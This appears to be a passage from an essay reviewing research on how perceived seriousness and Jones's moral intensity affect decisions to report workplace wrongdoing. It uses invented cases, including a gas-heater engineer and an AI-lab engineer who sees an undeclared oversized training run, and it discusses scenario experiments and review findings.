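# Moral intensity and the perceived seriousness of wrongdoing in decisions to report it

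## Seeing wrongdoing at work and deciding whether to report it

Whistleblowing occurs when a current or former member of an organization discloses its wrongdoing to someone who may be able to act on it. People who see wrongdoing at work do not report all of it. The same accountant may report a forged invoice but not padded expenses, and of two nurses who see the same error, perhaps only one reports it. Researchers in management, psychology and accounting have tried for decades to explain these differences. In *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues (2021) gathered 217 studies on the intention to report, with 289,458 participants, including nurses, auditors, police officers, athletes and teachers.

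One of the factors these researchers study most often is how serious the wrong seems to the person who sees it. Some ask observers to rate its seriousness overall. Others use moral intensity, a term the management scholar Thomas Jones introduced in 1991 for how strongly the features of an issue itself call for a moral response. Most of this research concerns familiar wrongs such as fraud, theft and unsafe products. It is much less clear what either idea implies about a danger that is very large but uncertain, disputed and spread over everyone, which is how many people see the risks of advanced artificial intelligence.

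### What counts as whistleblowing

Later researchers most often use the definition of whistleblowing that the management scholars Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985): "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" that the employer controls, "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action".

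Near and Miceli's definition of whistle-blowing took a side in several disputes. Some earlier writers had counted only disclosures to outsiders. Near and Miceli included complaints inside the organization because nobody had yet compared the two, and because telling anyone at all can threaten an organization by showing that someone knows of the wrong and means to stop it. They also included people whose job obliges them to report, such as internal auditors. One of their examples is an auditor in the US Defense Department who complained that his superiors had transferred him against his will after he reported a contractor's prices for aircraft parts. They left out people with the authority to stop the practice themselves, so a manager who uses that authority to halt a production line is not a whistle-blower.

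Near and Miceli took the word "illegitimate" from the sociologist Max Weber, for whom an organization's activity is legitimate when its members and the wider society accept that the organization has the authority to do it. For example, some firms once required employees to buy the firm's own products, and this became illegitimate when employees stopped accepting it. An employee who merely dislikes an accepted practice and suggests a better one is therefore not a whistleblower. But since acceptance can vary between groups, Near and Miceli conceded that illegitimacy is "in the eye of the beholder", and that what looks wrong to the person reporting may look correct to the people in charge.

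### Two engineers

Two invented cases show how different the same decision can be.

An engineer at a company that makes gas heaters finds in an old file that colleagues made up the results of a safety test on a valve. Thousands of the heaters are already in people's homes, and the complaints folder lists customers the valve has injured.

Another engineer works for an AI developer in a country that has agreed with others to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a single AI model. Training is the long calculation that produces a model from data. In the company's computing records, he sees a training run well above the limit, and he learns that nobody has declared it. The run has hurt no one and may never do so.

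A government that secretly breaks an international agreement on AI still benefits from everyone else's restraint, so proposed agreements may rely on insiders, people whose work lets them see facts about an organization that outsiders cannot. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) suggest that an international whistleblower programme, an office that receives and investigates tips and gives people incentives to send them, could make cheating less attractive by raising the chance of discovery.

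### The steps before a report

Near and Miceli described whistleblowing as a process in which the observer first decides whether an activity is wrongful and then whether to report it. For each decision, they listed the conditions that make a "yes" more likely. The organization then decides whether to stop the activity and whether to punish the person who complained. Their account and later work can be divided into six steps for the observer: a person has to notice the act, judge it wrong, judge it serious, feel responsible for doing something, expect a report to work, and accept the personal consequences.

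People can have the facts in front of them and still not notice wrongdoing. Jordan (2007), in *Taking the First Step Toward a Moral Action*, retells the experience of a recall coordinator at Ford in the 1970s, when the Ford Pinto's fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear collision. The coordinator reviewed the evidence, including photographs of a burnt-out car in which several people had died, and voted against a recall. He later wrote that concern for people's lives had kept him awake at night when he started the job, but that over time it had faded into something "removed" and "dispassionate". The heater engineer could likewise treat a forged test as routine paperwork. The AI engineer faces a different problem, because a training run above the limit looks much like one below it to anyone who does not know both the limit and what the company declared.

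According to Near and Miceli, people are more likely to judge an act wrong if it conflicts with their own values or the organization's professed values, and if the evidence is unambiguous. Hardly anyone defends forged safety tests, but the AI engineer's colleagues may think the limit foolish or argue that the run is really two runs, and he may wonder whether they may be right.

Near and Miceli placed seriousness in the second decision, where someone may be quite sure that an act is wrong and still think it too minor to report.

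How responsible people feel depends partly on their job. An auditor or a safety officer has a formal duty, while most other employees feel only generally answerable for their employer's conduct. Nicholls and colleagues list personal responsibility, role responsibility, and displacement of responsibility, which means shifting the duty onto someone else, such as a superior.

Before reporting, the observer also has to know where to take the complaint, believe that it would stop the wrong, and see no easier way to stop it. Near and Miceli drew on expectancy theory, which holds that people's motivation to act depends on how much they want an outcome and how likely they think their action is to bring it about. If the theory is right, a person can think a wrong is terrible and still have little motivation to report it because they expect nothing to change.

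In the last step, the observer considers the personal risks of reporting. These include retaliation, meaning harm done to a person because he or she reported. How much this risk matters depends on whether the observer could find another job and has friends or family to rely on. Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board, an agency that protects federal employees from unfair treatment. The board sent questionnaires to 12,000 randomly selected federal employees, and about 65% replied. Around 80% of respondents put the effectiveness of a report among the two considerations that would matter most, and around 40% chose protection from retaliation. The survey covered only one government and relied on employees' accounts of their own motives, so it is weak evidence of what drives actual decisions to report.

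### Rest's four components

Near and Miceli argued that every case must go through their stages in the same order. Psychologists of moral behaviour have been less sure that the order is fixed. James Rest's 1986 scheme, the most influential, divides moral action into four components. Jones built his account of moral intensity on this scheme, so the components matter for much of the research on seriousness.

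Rest's four components are moral sensitivity, moral judgment, moral motivation and moral character. In *Putting the Pieces Back Together*, Moores, Smith and Limayem (2018) describe sensitivity as recognizing that a moral problem exists and understanding how an act leads to harm. They describe judgment as deciding which course is most justifiable, motivation as the degree of commitment to that course, and character as what it takes to carry it out and persist. Researchers in business ethics, including Sims and Bingham (2017) in *The Moderating Effect of Religiosity*, usually relabel the four as awareness, judgment, intention and behaviour.

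The relabelling makes the components easier to measure but changes them a little. A person can state an intention on a questionnaire in a few seconds, whereas Rest's "motivation" is a commitment that has to hold up against other things the person wants. "Behaviour" may mean a single act, while Rest's "character" includes continuing after the first complaint has failed.

The heater engineer can fail at any of the four points. She may not realise what the forged sheet means for the customers who complained. She may realise it but decide that loyalty to her colleagues comes first. She may decide that she ought to report it but care more about her promotion. Or she may resolve to report it and then give up when her manager ignores her. Moral judgment seems to explain only a small part of how people behave. Jordan cites earlier reviews in which differences in moral judgment explained about 10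 to 15% of the variation in moral behaviour.

Rest and his colleagues wrote in 1999 that the components have no set order in time and that they influence one another in both directions. Moores and colleagues write that, as a result, a person may fail to act because he refuses to recognize the moral issue or because he plays down the reasons for acting. An employee who is afraid of losing his job may persuade himself that the wrong was minor. If this happens often, a low rating of seriousness from someone who kept silent is hard to interpret, because it could be either a cause or a result of the silence.

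Jones objected that the models of his day described the decision-maker and the stages of the decision but left out the issue itself. They did not distinguish between releasing a dangerous product and stealing office supplies. He proposed adding moral intensity, which has six components, and suggested that it affects all four components of Rest's model.

### Perceived seriousness and what it is not

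Perceived seriousness is an observer's judgment of how grave a wrong is. Researchers usually measure it on a short rating scale, sometimes with a single question. It is easy to confuse with the harm the act really does, whether the act is illegal, the type of wrongdoing, and the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a technician at a water company sees a colleague copy last week's colour readings into this week's log. She thinks little of it, because the colour never changes. She doesn't know that a corroding pipe has begun to shed rust and lead into the water, which a fresh colour reading would have revealed, so she perceives the wrongdoing as minor even though the actual harm is large. Copying the readings is also illegal, but she is appalled instead by the company's practice of taking samples only from streets with new pipes, which is legal. Later she hears a rumour that someone has been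 copying the lead readings too. This is the same type of wrongdoing, a falsified record, but she thinks it very serious. Her evidence for it is much weaker, though, because she saw the colour readings being copied but has only heard about the lead.

Researchers treat evidence, seriousness and type of wrongdoing as separate factors. Near and Miceli (1985) list unambiguous evidence among the conditions for judging an act wrong, and serious impact among the conditions for reporting it. *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions* (Miceli and Near, 1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organizations and also treated convincing evidence and seriousness as distinct conditions. Type and seriousness are more closely related. Among the management accountants in *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), the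 type of wrongdoing was related to how serious the issue seemed, as one would expect if some kinds of wrong generally look worse than others. Researchers still have reason to measure both, because two wrongs of the same type can differ greatly in seriousness, as the water company example shows.

Confusing these things would be especially damaging in the AI engineer's case. He may have excellent evidence, because he has the computer records, and the agreement may clearly have been breached. But how serious he thinks the breach is will depend on what he believes an oversized training run could lead to, and he has much less evidence for judging the consequences than the heater engineer, who has her complaints folder.

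Nicholls and colleagues use "moral intensity" in their review to name a theme about the strength of the observer's morals, whereas Jones uses the term for a characteristic of the issue.

### Saying that one would report, and reporting

Reporting intention is what people say they would do about a wrong, usually one that a researcher has described to them. Reporting behaviour is what people who saw a wrong did about it. Only evidence about real observers can show how far the two differ, but most of the research is about intention. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 117 gave participants a hypothetical case, 70 asked for general views on whistleblowing and on what would lead people to report, and 30 looked at intentions during past events.

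It makes sense to study people's intention to report wrongdoing because few people ever blow the whistle, and Nicholls and colleagues regard intention as the closest thing to the behaviour that researchers can study across many settings. In a scenario study, participants read about an invented wrong and rate how likely they would be to report it. The researcher can change one fact, such as how many people a faulty heater has injured, keep everything else the same, and see how the ratings differ.

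Participants in a scenario study avoid most of the difficulty of reporting. Someone who reads that an engineer has forged a safety test does not have to notice the forgery, wonder whether there is an innocent explanation, or find out whom to tell. He has no colleagues to face the next morning and risks nothing by ticking "very likely". The scenario therefore gives a fairly clean measure of how seriousness affects what people think they would do when they are told the facts.

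Researchers who want to study behaviour have to find people who saw real wrongdoing, often by surveying a workforce. This also lets them count non-reporting observers, the people who saw wrongdoing and told no one able to act on it. But they cannot vary the wrongdoing, they depend on respondents' memories, and they miss people who never recognized what they saw as wrong. Respondents also rate the seriousness of the wrongdoing after they have decided what to do about it, so the self-persuasion that Rest's scheme allows for may already have affected their ratings.

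Collections of famous cases have a different gap. Beri and Baker drew their 30 whistleblowers at random from public lists, and they note that the sample includes only people whose reports succeeded. They tried to compensate by recording what was known, where possible, about colleagues who had kept quiet. Their cases also suggest that whistleblowers seldom report just once. Half went first to someone outside the organization, and more than 80% had done so by their last report. Researchers who ask people whether they would report wrongdoing in a scenario are usually asking about the first attempt.

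## Jones's moral intensity and its six components

Before 1991, researchers who modelled ethical decisions in business explained them mostly by the person and the setting. They measured, for example, how maturely someone reasoned about right and wrong, or whether the employer had a code of conduct and punished people who broke it. Jones objected in the *Academy of Management Review* that these variables stay the same whether a manager is stealing office supplies or selling a dangerous product.

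Jones defined moral intensity as "the extent of issue-related moral imperative in a situation", and he regarded all six of its components as characteristics of the issue. He thought the decision-maker's personality and the employer's culture also mattered, but he treated them as separate influences.

The idea that a graver matter calls for a stronger response is much older. *The Role of Moral Intensity in Moral Judgments* (Morris and McDonald, 2013; first published in 1995) traces it to moral philosophy and law. Philosophers have held that how responsible a person is depends on the kind of harm, the urgency of the situation and how free the person was to choose. Courts generally award more compensation for physical harm than for any other kind, and impose heavier penalties for economic wrongs than for psychological ones.

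In 1989, before Jones published his list, Collins proposed six other features of an issue that affect how strongly people condemn it: whether the act was intentional, visible, severe, repeated, permanent and verifiable. Only severity clearly overlaps with Jones's components. The choice of list matters for whistleblowing, because an engineer who finds a forged safety test will want to know whether her colleagues did it on purpose and whether she can prove it, and Jones's components cover neither question.

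### The six components

Magnitude of consequences is the total harm or benefit an act causes for those it affects. In Jones's examples, an act that injures 1,000 people has a greater magnitude than one that causes the same injury to 10, and an act that kills someone has a greater magnitude than one that causes a minor injury. The first comparison only requires counting people, but the second requires ranking different kinds of harm. Jones did not provide a ranking, so anyone who wants to compare one death with 500 broken arms has to supply one.

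Social consensus is the degree to which people agree that an act is wrong or right. Jones thought there was more agreement that it is wrong to bribe a customs official in Texas than in Mexico. He included the component because people find it hard to do the right thing when they do not know what it is, and agreement among others reduces the doubt. A practice that everybody accepts therefore scores low on this component, however much damage it does.

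Probability of effect is the chance that the act takes place and that it causes the predicted harm or benefit. In Jones's example, selling a gun to a known armed robber has a greater probability of harm than selling one to a law-abiding citizen. The two chances multiply. If there is a 50% chance that a manufacturer will sell 1,000 faulty heaters, and each heater sold has a 2% chance of injuring someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000, or 10. When an observer learns of a wrong that has already happened, the chance of the act is 100%, and only the chance that it causes harm is uncertain.

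Temporal immediacy is higher the sooner an act's consequences follow. Jones compared two drugs that each harm 1% of the people who take them, and the one that causes acute nervous reactions soon afterwards has greater immediacy than the one that causes nervous disorders after 20 years. Part of the difference may be one of probability, since someone could find a treatment within 20 years. Morris and McDonald measure the interval from the act to its consequences, but an observer who learns of the wrongdoing from an old file probably cares more about how soon the next injury will come.

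Proximity is how near the person deciding feels to the victims, socially, culturally, psychologically or physically. Layoffs in a manager's own unit have greater proximity than layoffs in a remote plant. Jones also suggested that, for North Americans, the sale of dangerous pesticides in the United States has greater proximity than their sale in Latin America. A manager in Peru would rank the two sales the other way round, although the pesticide and the harm are the same. Proximity therefore fits awkwardly with the other components, because it depends at least partly on the person deciding.

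Concentration of effect is higher when a harm of a given size falls on fewer people. Jones gives the example of a company changing its warranty policy. Denying coverage to 10 people with claims of $10,000 each has a more concentrated effect than denying it to 10,000 people with claims of $10 each, and so, other things being equal, has greater moral intensity.

### Ten large losses or ten thousand small ones

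Both versions of the warranty change cost customers $100,000 in total. Whether the first is morally worse, or only seems worse, depends partly on how one measures harm.

Suppose each customer has savings of $20,000. Economists often assume that people's welfare rises with the logarithm of what they own, so a dollar matters more to someone who has less. Losing $10,000 then lowers a person's welfare by ln(20,000/10,000), or about 0.693 units, for a total of 6.93 units across ten people. Losing $10 lowers a person's welfare by about 0.0005 units, for a total of 5.00 units across 10,000 people. The concentrated loss is about 39% worse. If every customer had $1 million, the two totals would be 0.1005 and 0.1000, almost the same.

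This calculation supports the view that the concentrated loss is worse, but only because it does more total harm, and that extra harm belongs under magnitude of consequences. Testing whether concentration matters by itself requires equal totals. If each of the 10,000 customers loses $13.86 instead of $10, both groups lose 6.93 units.

Classical utilitarians, who hold that only total welfare counts, should now be indifferent between the two. If they still feel worse about the ten, they can attribute the feeling to psychology, because we can easily picture a person who has lost half her savings but are hardly moved by a missing $13.86.

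The philosopher T. M. Scanlon and others reject adding up losses across people. In their view, an act must be justifiable to each person it affects, so the comparison is between what individuals stand to lose. Each of the ten can complain of losing half her savings. Nobody in the larger group has a complaint nearly as strong, and their weak complaints do not combine into a strong one. On this view, how concentrated the harm is matters morally.

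Their view becomes harder to apply when the harm is a risk. Suppose a faulty valve gives each of 10,000 households a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone will suffer a serious burn. Beforehand, each household can complain only of a small risk, so the harm would score low on concentration. Afterwards, about ten people have serious burns, so it would score high.

Insiders also have a practical reason not to treat dispersed harms as less pressing. A customer who loses $10,000 will probably complain or sue, but one who loses $10 may never notice. Outsiders are therefore less likely to discover a dispersed wrong, which makes a report from inside the company more valuable.

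### How the components combine

Jones expected moral intensity to rise when any one component rose and the others stayed the same. He argued that the six components together define an issue's intensity but, as Morris and McDonald note, he did not specify how to measure their combined effect.

The obvious ways to combine the six components, adding and multiplying, give different results. If an act is certain to do no harm, the size of the harm it might have done is irrelevant. Multiplying reflects this, because a probability of zero makes the product zero, whereas adding would still count the size of the harm. But multiplying works badly for social consensus. When Jones wrote, people disagreed about whether some gravely harmful practices were wrong, and it would be odd if complete disagreement reduced the intensity of those practices to zero.

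Jones predicted that moral intensity would affect all four of Rest's stages. People facing a more intense issue would more often recognize it as a moral one, reason about it in a more sophisticated way, more often intend to do what is right, and more often do it. He placed the organization's influence only at the last two stages, forming an intention and acting on it.

Moores and colleagues tested the four stages using a single six-item measure of intensity. Intensity strongly prompted moral judgment, but recognizing the issue as a moral one had no significant effect once they took intensity into account. People may often go straight from the facts of a case to a verdict, without first deciding that they face a moral problem. The heater engineer who reads about injured customers might think "we have to stop selling these" before she thinks about ethics.

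### Scoring the forged safety test

One way to use the components is to rate a case on each and add the ratings. *Moral Intensity Dimension Ratings Across Clinical Vignettes*, a supplement to a preprint, does this for 12 invented medical cases. Each case has a score from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) on each component, for a maximum of 30, and the totals range from 20 to 28. Cases with the same total can still differ on individual components. Two cases total 26, but one scores higher on proximity and the other on concentration.

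The table below applies the same scale to the forged test on the gas heater. The scores are rough judgments, and others might reasonably score it differently. The second column covers the harm to customers the valve has injured, and the third covers the risk to every household that owns the heater.

| Component | Counting the injured customers | Counting every household at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | 4: injuries, but no known deaths | 4: the same total harm |
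| Social consensus | 5: hardly anyone defends forging a safety test | 5: the same |
| Probability of effect | 5: the harm has already happened | 2: most valves will probably never fail |
| Temporal immediacy | 5: the injuries have begun | 3: a valve may fail tomorrow or in ten years |
| Proximity | 3: strangers, but she has read their complaints | 2: strangers about whom she knows nothing |
| Concentration of effect | 4: a few people bear serious harm | 2: thousands share a small risk |
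| Total | 26 | 18 |

The forged sheet scores 26 in one column and 18 in the other, although the engineer knows the same facts in both. She will probably think in terms of the second column, because the complaints folder is on her desk. The AI engineer has no injured people to count, so he can use only the third column.

The totals also overstate intensity, because a case that scored 1 on all six components would still have 6 points, or 20% of the maximum. Adding the scores assumes that one point of proximity is worth as much as one point of magnitude, which Jones never claimed.

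### An observer faces two acts

Jones wrote mainly about people deciding whether to do something themselves. The heater engineer did not forge the test, so she has two acts to consider, the forgery and her own report. The six components apply separately to each.

Whistleblowing researchers have not agreed on whether Jones's components describe the wrongdoing or the act of reporting it. Kaptein (2020), in *How Much You See Is How You Respond*, applies all six to the wrongdoing that the employee has observed, and cites at least one earlier study of whistleblowing for each. In the discussion at the end of their review, Nicholls and colleagues describe most of them as features of the report. They take consequences to be those of blowing the whistle, consensus to be about whether blowing the whistle is ethical, and time to be the delay between the report and any action on it. They tie only proximity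 to the victim, and they treat probability as the chance that other people might also blow the whistle, which is quite far from Jones's meaning.

The two readings can give opposite scores. Almost everyone agrees that forging a safety test is wrong, but many of the engineer's colleagues may think going to a regulator is disloyal. The valve is hurting people now, but a regulator might take a year to respond.

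The difference is clearest for magnitude. Suppose the valve has injured 40 people and will injure 10 more unless the company recalls the heaters, and the engineer's report has an even chance of causing a recall. The forgery is responsible for 50 injuries in all, but the report can be expected to prevent only 5. The 50 will matter most to her if she mainly wants her colleagues held to account, but if she mainly wants to protect customers, she should think about the 5 and whether some other step would prevent more. When a questionnaire has an item on how much harm "the situation" involves, researchers cannot tell which number a respondent had in mind.

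Proximity is the most confusing of the six components. The victims of the forgery are the customers, and feeling close to them is a reason to report. But a report can also harm the colleagues who forged the test, and in a small team they may be friends whose children she knows. Nicholls and colleagues found six studies of closeness to the wrongdoer, and in all six, the closer people were, the less they intended to report. Proximity can therefore make a report more or less likely, depending on whether the researcher means closeness to the victims or to the wrongdoer. Averaging the two kinds of study would suggest that proximity hardly matters, even if both kinds of closeness had strong effects.

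### Whether people perceive six components

Jones proposed the six components as features of the issue, but most tests measure how people perceive them. Morris and McDonald ran one of the first such tests. In an earlier test, Jones and Huber examined five of the six components, and only social consensus had a separate effect on moral judgment.

Morris and McDonald gave 182 undergraduates on a management course three short cases. In the first, a bicycle company could pay a bribe to secure future profits. In the second, managers considered dumping solvents down a storm drain. In the third, a bookshop promised a delivery date it might not meet. Each case came in four versions that varied two of Jones's components. The solvents, for example, would cause harm either in the students' own area or far away, and either immediately or decades later.

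The students often did not notice the differences the researchers had written into the scenarios. Those who read that the solvents would do harm decades later rated the consequences as about as immediate (3.71 out of 5) as those who read that the harm would come at once (3.67). Describing the bribe as a payment for entry to a foreign market, rather than for a domestic contract, barely changed how much agreement the students thought there was about it. Only three of the seven comparisons, those for probability, proximity and concentration, clearly came out as the researchers intended.

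The students' own perceptions nevertheless predicted their judgments fairly well. After Morris and McDonald controlled for age, gender and two measures of the students' tendency to give answers that made them look good, the perceived components explained a further 18% of the variation in judgments of the bribe, 28% for the solvents and 41% for the late book. Perceived social consensus was the strongest predictor in all three cases. Students were also more willing to accept the act in all three cases when they thought its benefits were larger.

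Part of this may come from the questionnaire. The students judged the act and then rated how many people would agree that it was wrong, and someone who thinks that dumping solvents is wrong probably assumes that most people do. Social consensus could then appear to cause the judgment when it partly results from it.

In the solvent case, concentration tended to have the opposite effect from the one Jones predicted. Students who thought only a few people would bear the harm were, if anything, less opposed to the dumping. Jones's definition holds the total harm fixed, so fewer victims means more harm for each. The students presumably did not hold it fixed, and took fewer victims to mean less harm overall.

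Later researchers used factor analysis, which sorts questions into groups whose answers tend to rise and fall together. If people perceive six separate components, a questionnaire that covers all of them should produce six groups. Some questions in the 12-item Perceived Moral Intensity Scale came from a 1996 survey of marketing professionals by Singhapakdi and colleagues. Two studies of the scale found three groups, after the researchers dropped the two questions on concentration because they did not capture Jones's idea of it. Answers about magnitude, probability and immediacy formed one group, in effect a judgment of how much harm is likely to happen soon. Proximity formed a second group and social consensus a third.

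The accountants in *How Does Moral Intensity Impact the Moral Judgments and Whistleblowing Intentions* rated only overall harm and societal pressure. This is close to the three-group result without proximity.

Moores and colleagues argue that moral intensity should not be split up, because Jones defined it as one construct. They treat it as formative, which means that its components make up the whole but need not rise and fall together, much as savings and debts both count towards a person's wealth. When they did split intensity into several factors, their results did not change significantly.

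If they are right, factor analysis shows only that people's ratings of magnitude and probability moved together in the cases they read, not that the two are the same thing. In stories about bribes and faulty products, the harms that sound large usually also sound likely and near. To test whether people can rate the components separately, researchers would need cases in which the harm is enormous but improbable, or certain but far off. An engineer rating an undeclared training run, for example, would have to decide how much a large magnitude should count when the probability is unknown.

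The components do not predict decisions equally well. In *Moral Intensity*, Kusyk and Schwartz (2025) classified 125 empirical papers by how each component related to awareness, judgment, intention and behaviour. Only magnitude of consequences and social consensus had consistent positive associations. The associations were moderate for immediacy, probability and concentration, and weak for proximity. Kusyk and Schwartz conclude that both the evidence and the theory count against moral intensity as a construct in its present form.

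These results suggest that all six components are useful as a checklist, but that ordinary people rate perhaps three of them separately. Concentration has had the weakest results, since researchers have struggled to write a question about it that respondents understand as Jones meant it. The weak results for proximity are harder to interpret, because some studies may have confused nearness to the victim with nearness to the wrongdoer.

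### Whether the organization shapes intensity

Jones assumed that an issue's moral intensity is the same for everyone who considers it. Morris and McDonald disagreed, arguing that people take in information selectively and rely on rules of thumb. Their results gave this view some support.

In Jones's model, an organization can make people less likely to act on an intense issue, but it cannot make the issue itself less intense. Kelley and Elm studied how people experience ethical issues at work and concluded that some settings change the intensity of the issue. If they are right, an employee in one company may find a forged record alarming while an employee in another finds it trivial, before either has thought about the risks of speaking up.

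*Comparative Analysis of Jones’ and Kelley’s Ethical Decision-Making Models* (2014) compared the two models using structural equation modelling, which tests how well a proposed set of causes and effects matches survey data. Kelley and Elm's model fitted better. The paper concludes that moral intensity is a subjective perception that organizational factors influence, and that it does not exist objectively.

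The conclusion seems stronger than the method allows. Survey data on perceptions can show that organizations affect how people perceive moral intensity, but they cannot show that intensity doesn't exist apart from those perceptions. If managers at the heater company talk about safety tests as paperwork, fewer employees will see a forged test as dangerous, yet the valve will injure just as many people. Later experiments also give Jones some support. Each participant read both a mild and a grave version of a case, and the version affected how unethical the act seemed to them, even though their own ratings of its intensity did not predict their judgments.

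His reply works best for magnitude, probability, immediacy and concentration, which concern what happens to the victims. It works less well for social consensus, which consists of what people think. Jones meant agreement in society, but an employee who wonders whether "most people" would object to a practice may think first of the people she works with. If they all do it, she may believe the consensus favours it.

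Kaptein's survey of 3,076 employees in the United States fits this account. The more often employees had observed unethical behaviour of any kind in their organization, the less they intended to report it internally, although each additional observation had a smaller effect. Kaptein's explanation is that people who frequently see wrongdoing come to think of it as normal and of reporting it as abnormal. He measured intentions and did not ask employees how wrong they thought the behaviour was, so the survey cannot confirm that the organization had lowered their sense of its intensity. Employees who had observed more unethical behaviour were also more inclined to report it externally. If they had simply stopped seeing it as wrong, one would expect that inclination to fall too.

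## Scenario experiments on seriousness and the intention to report

Surveys such as Kaptein's compare employees whose companies may differ in many ways. In a scenario experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of an invented story, so the groups should differ only in what they have read.

### An experiment about flour dust

In *Consequence Seriousness, Gender, and Intentions to Blow the Whistle*, Wise, Barnett and Brown (1997) gave 128 business students at two southern US universities a story about Franklin, a night-shift foreman at a flour mill. His company has a new process that makes better flour but gives off more dust than the mill's equipment can handle. Better equipment will not be available for at least two years, and competitors might get there first. The general manager therefore runs the process only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., so that nobody will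 detect the extra dust.

Half the students read that the dust caused minor irritation of the throat and lungs and posed little long-term risk. The other half read that it was linked to serious lung disease and posed a long-term threat to the health of employees and the surrounding community. The rest of the story was the same.

The students then said how likely they would be, in Franklin's place, to notify the appropriate authorities. They answered on four nine-point scales, with ends such as "likely" and "unlikely". They also rated how serious the consequences were, and Wise and colleagues used these ratings to confirm that the two versions came across as intended.

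Students who read about lung disease scored 6.63 on average, and those who read about irritation scored 5.84. The gap is about 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read about lung disease would give the higher answer roughly 61% of the time. With only 64 students in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.7 standard deviations.

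Even the students who read about mild irritation leaned towards reporting, scoring above the scale's midpoint of 5. One possible reason is that the manager hides the dust in both versions, and hiding it may seem wrong whatever the dust does. Similarly, the AI engineer might want to report his employer's training run because it is undeclared, even if he has no idea how dangerous it is.

The difference between women and men was almost twice as large as the difference between the two versions. Women averaged 6.89 and men 5.36. Women who read about irritation (6.52) were more willing to report than men who read about lung disease (5.82).

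The experiment changed more than one of Jones's components of moral intensity. Lung disease is a graver harm than a sore throat but comes later, so the grave version had a greater magnitude of consequences and probably a lower temporal immediacy. The students' answers followed the difference in magnitude, so they either gave more weight to the size of the harm than to the delay or ignored the delay.

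### Fourteen positive results

Nicholls and colleagues' review includes 14 studies of whether the severity of a wrong affects people's intention to report it. All 14 found that the more severe the wrong, the stronger the intention. Few other factors in the review had such consistent results. Of 12 studies of gender, for example, five found that women were more willing to report and seven found that men were.

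The count does not measure how large the effect is. It would be the same for 14 studies in which severity barely mattered as for 14 in which it mattered more than anything else. Nicholls and colleagues sorted findings into themes rather than pooling them into an average effect.

The count is also incomplete. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English, and the 14 studies it lists under severity do not include the flour experiment or a 1988 study by Fritzsche. According to Wise and colleagues, Fritzsche's study found no significant link between serious consequences and whistleblowing.

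It is slightly suspicious that all 14 studies found a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to put down easily to chance. Suppose that the true effect is 0.4 standard deviations, as in the flour experiment, and that each study compared two groups with 224 people in total, about the median sample in the review. Each study would then have about an 85% chance of finding a significant effect, and the probability that all 14 would find one is 0.85 to the power of 14, or about 10%. The record would be less surprising if the true effect were larger than 0.4, or if some researchers found nothing and never published. I still expect seriousness to raise the intention to report, because 14 results in the same direction are hard to explain otherwise, but the count probably overstates how consistent the evidence is.

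Counts of studies can also hide mixed results within a single study. Nicholls and colleagues list six studies that linked moral intensity to stronger intentions to report and one that found only a partial link. Yet one of the six, Chen and Lai's *To blow or not to blow the whistle* (2014), found that only one of two aspects of moral intensity was related to people's intentions.

### Magnitude of consequences

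Magnitude of consequences has the most support of the six components. Chen and Lai had 533 people, with an average of about eight years' work experience, read a scenario and fill in an online questionnaire. Those who perceived more potential harm had a stronger intention to report. The conference paper *Moral Intensity Perceptions and Employees' Ethical Decision Making and Whistleblowing Intentions* likewise reports that employees who perceived more serious harm were more willing to report.

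The kind of harm may matter as well as the amount. *Strong Team Identity and Internal Whistleblowing*, an article in the trade magazine Strategic Finance, summarises earlier research as showing that people are more likely to report physical harm than economic or psychological harm. This fits with courts ranking physical harm above the other two, but a magazine's summary is weak evidence.

Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes You a Whistleblower?*, compared government employees in the United States and Indonesia. For the United States they used a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey with 42,020 valid questionnaires, and in Indonesia they asked 132 employees the same questions. With the other factors in their model held fixed, seriousness predicted intention to report with a coefficient of 0.109 in the United States and 0.214 in Indonesia. Public service motivation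 had larger coefficients in both countries (0.302 and 0.267).

The Indonesian sample is so small that the true coefficient could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.37, a range that includes the American figure. Latan and colleagues also used a different statistical method for each country. The results therefore don't show that seriousness matters twice as much in Indonesia.

A bigger problem is that Latan and colleagues asked how important two facts would be in encouraging people to report an illegal or wasteful activity, rather than describing a wrong and asking how serious it was. The facts were that the activity "might endanger people's lives" and that it was serious in terms of costs to the government. The American answers averaged 4.88 out of 5 for danger to life and 4.53 for cost. When answers cluster this close to the top of the scale, they can hardly predict who will report, which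 may be one reason why the American coefficient is so small. The small coefficient does not mean that American officials would ignore a danger to life.

### Social consensus

The evidence on social consensus is contradictory. Chen and Lai measured social pressure, which is close to consensus, and found that it was not related to people's overall intention to report. It did affect whether they would report inside or outside the organization, and its effect on that choice differed from that of potential harm.

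In *How Does Moral Intensity Impact the Moral Judgments and Whistleblowing Intentions*, 220 professional accountants, mostly certified public accountants, responded to two cases. Perceived harm seemed to affect how ethical they thought the conduct was, while perceived societal pressure seemed to affect whether they intended to report it. *Fostering Ethical Whistleblowing Intentions* also reports a significant relationship between social consensus and the intention to report.

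Accountants may be more sensitive to what others expect because they belong to a profession with a code of conduct and can lose their licence. Or "pressure" may mean different things to different people. Society may press an employee to expose a fraud while her colleagues press her to keep quiet, and if she is asked about pressure in general, she has to decide which to consider. Jones's component is narrower, since someone can be sure that everyone condemns forged safety tests and still feel no pressure to act.

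### Probability, immediacy and concentration

Much less is known about how the other components of moral intensity affect intention. In *Ethical Awareness, Ethical Judgment and Whistleblowing*, Latan, Chiappetta Jabbour and Lopes de Sousa Jabbour studied 162 external and 173 internal auditors in Indonesia. They followed Curtis and Taylor's earlier argument that only magnitude, probability and proximity are relevant to auditing, so they left out social consensus, temporal immediacy and concentration of effect.

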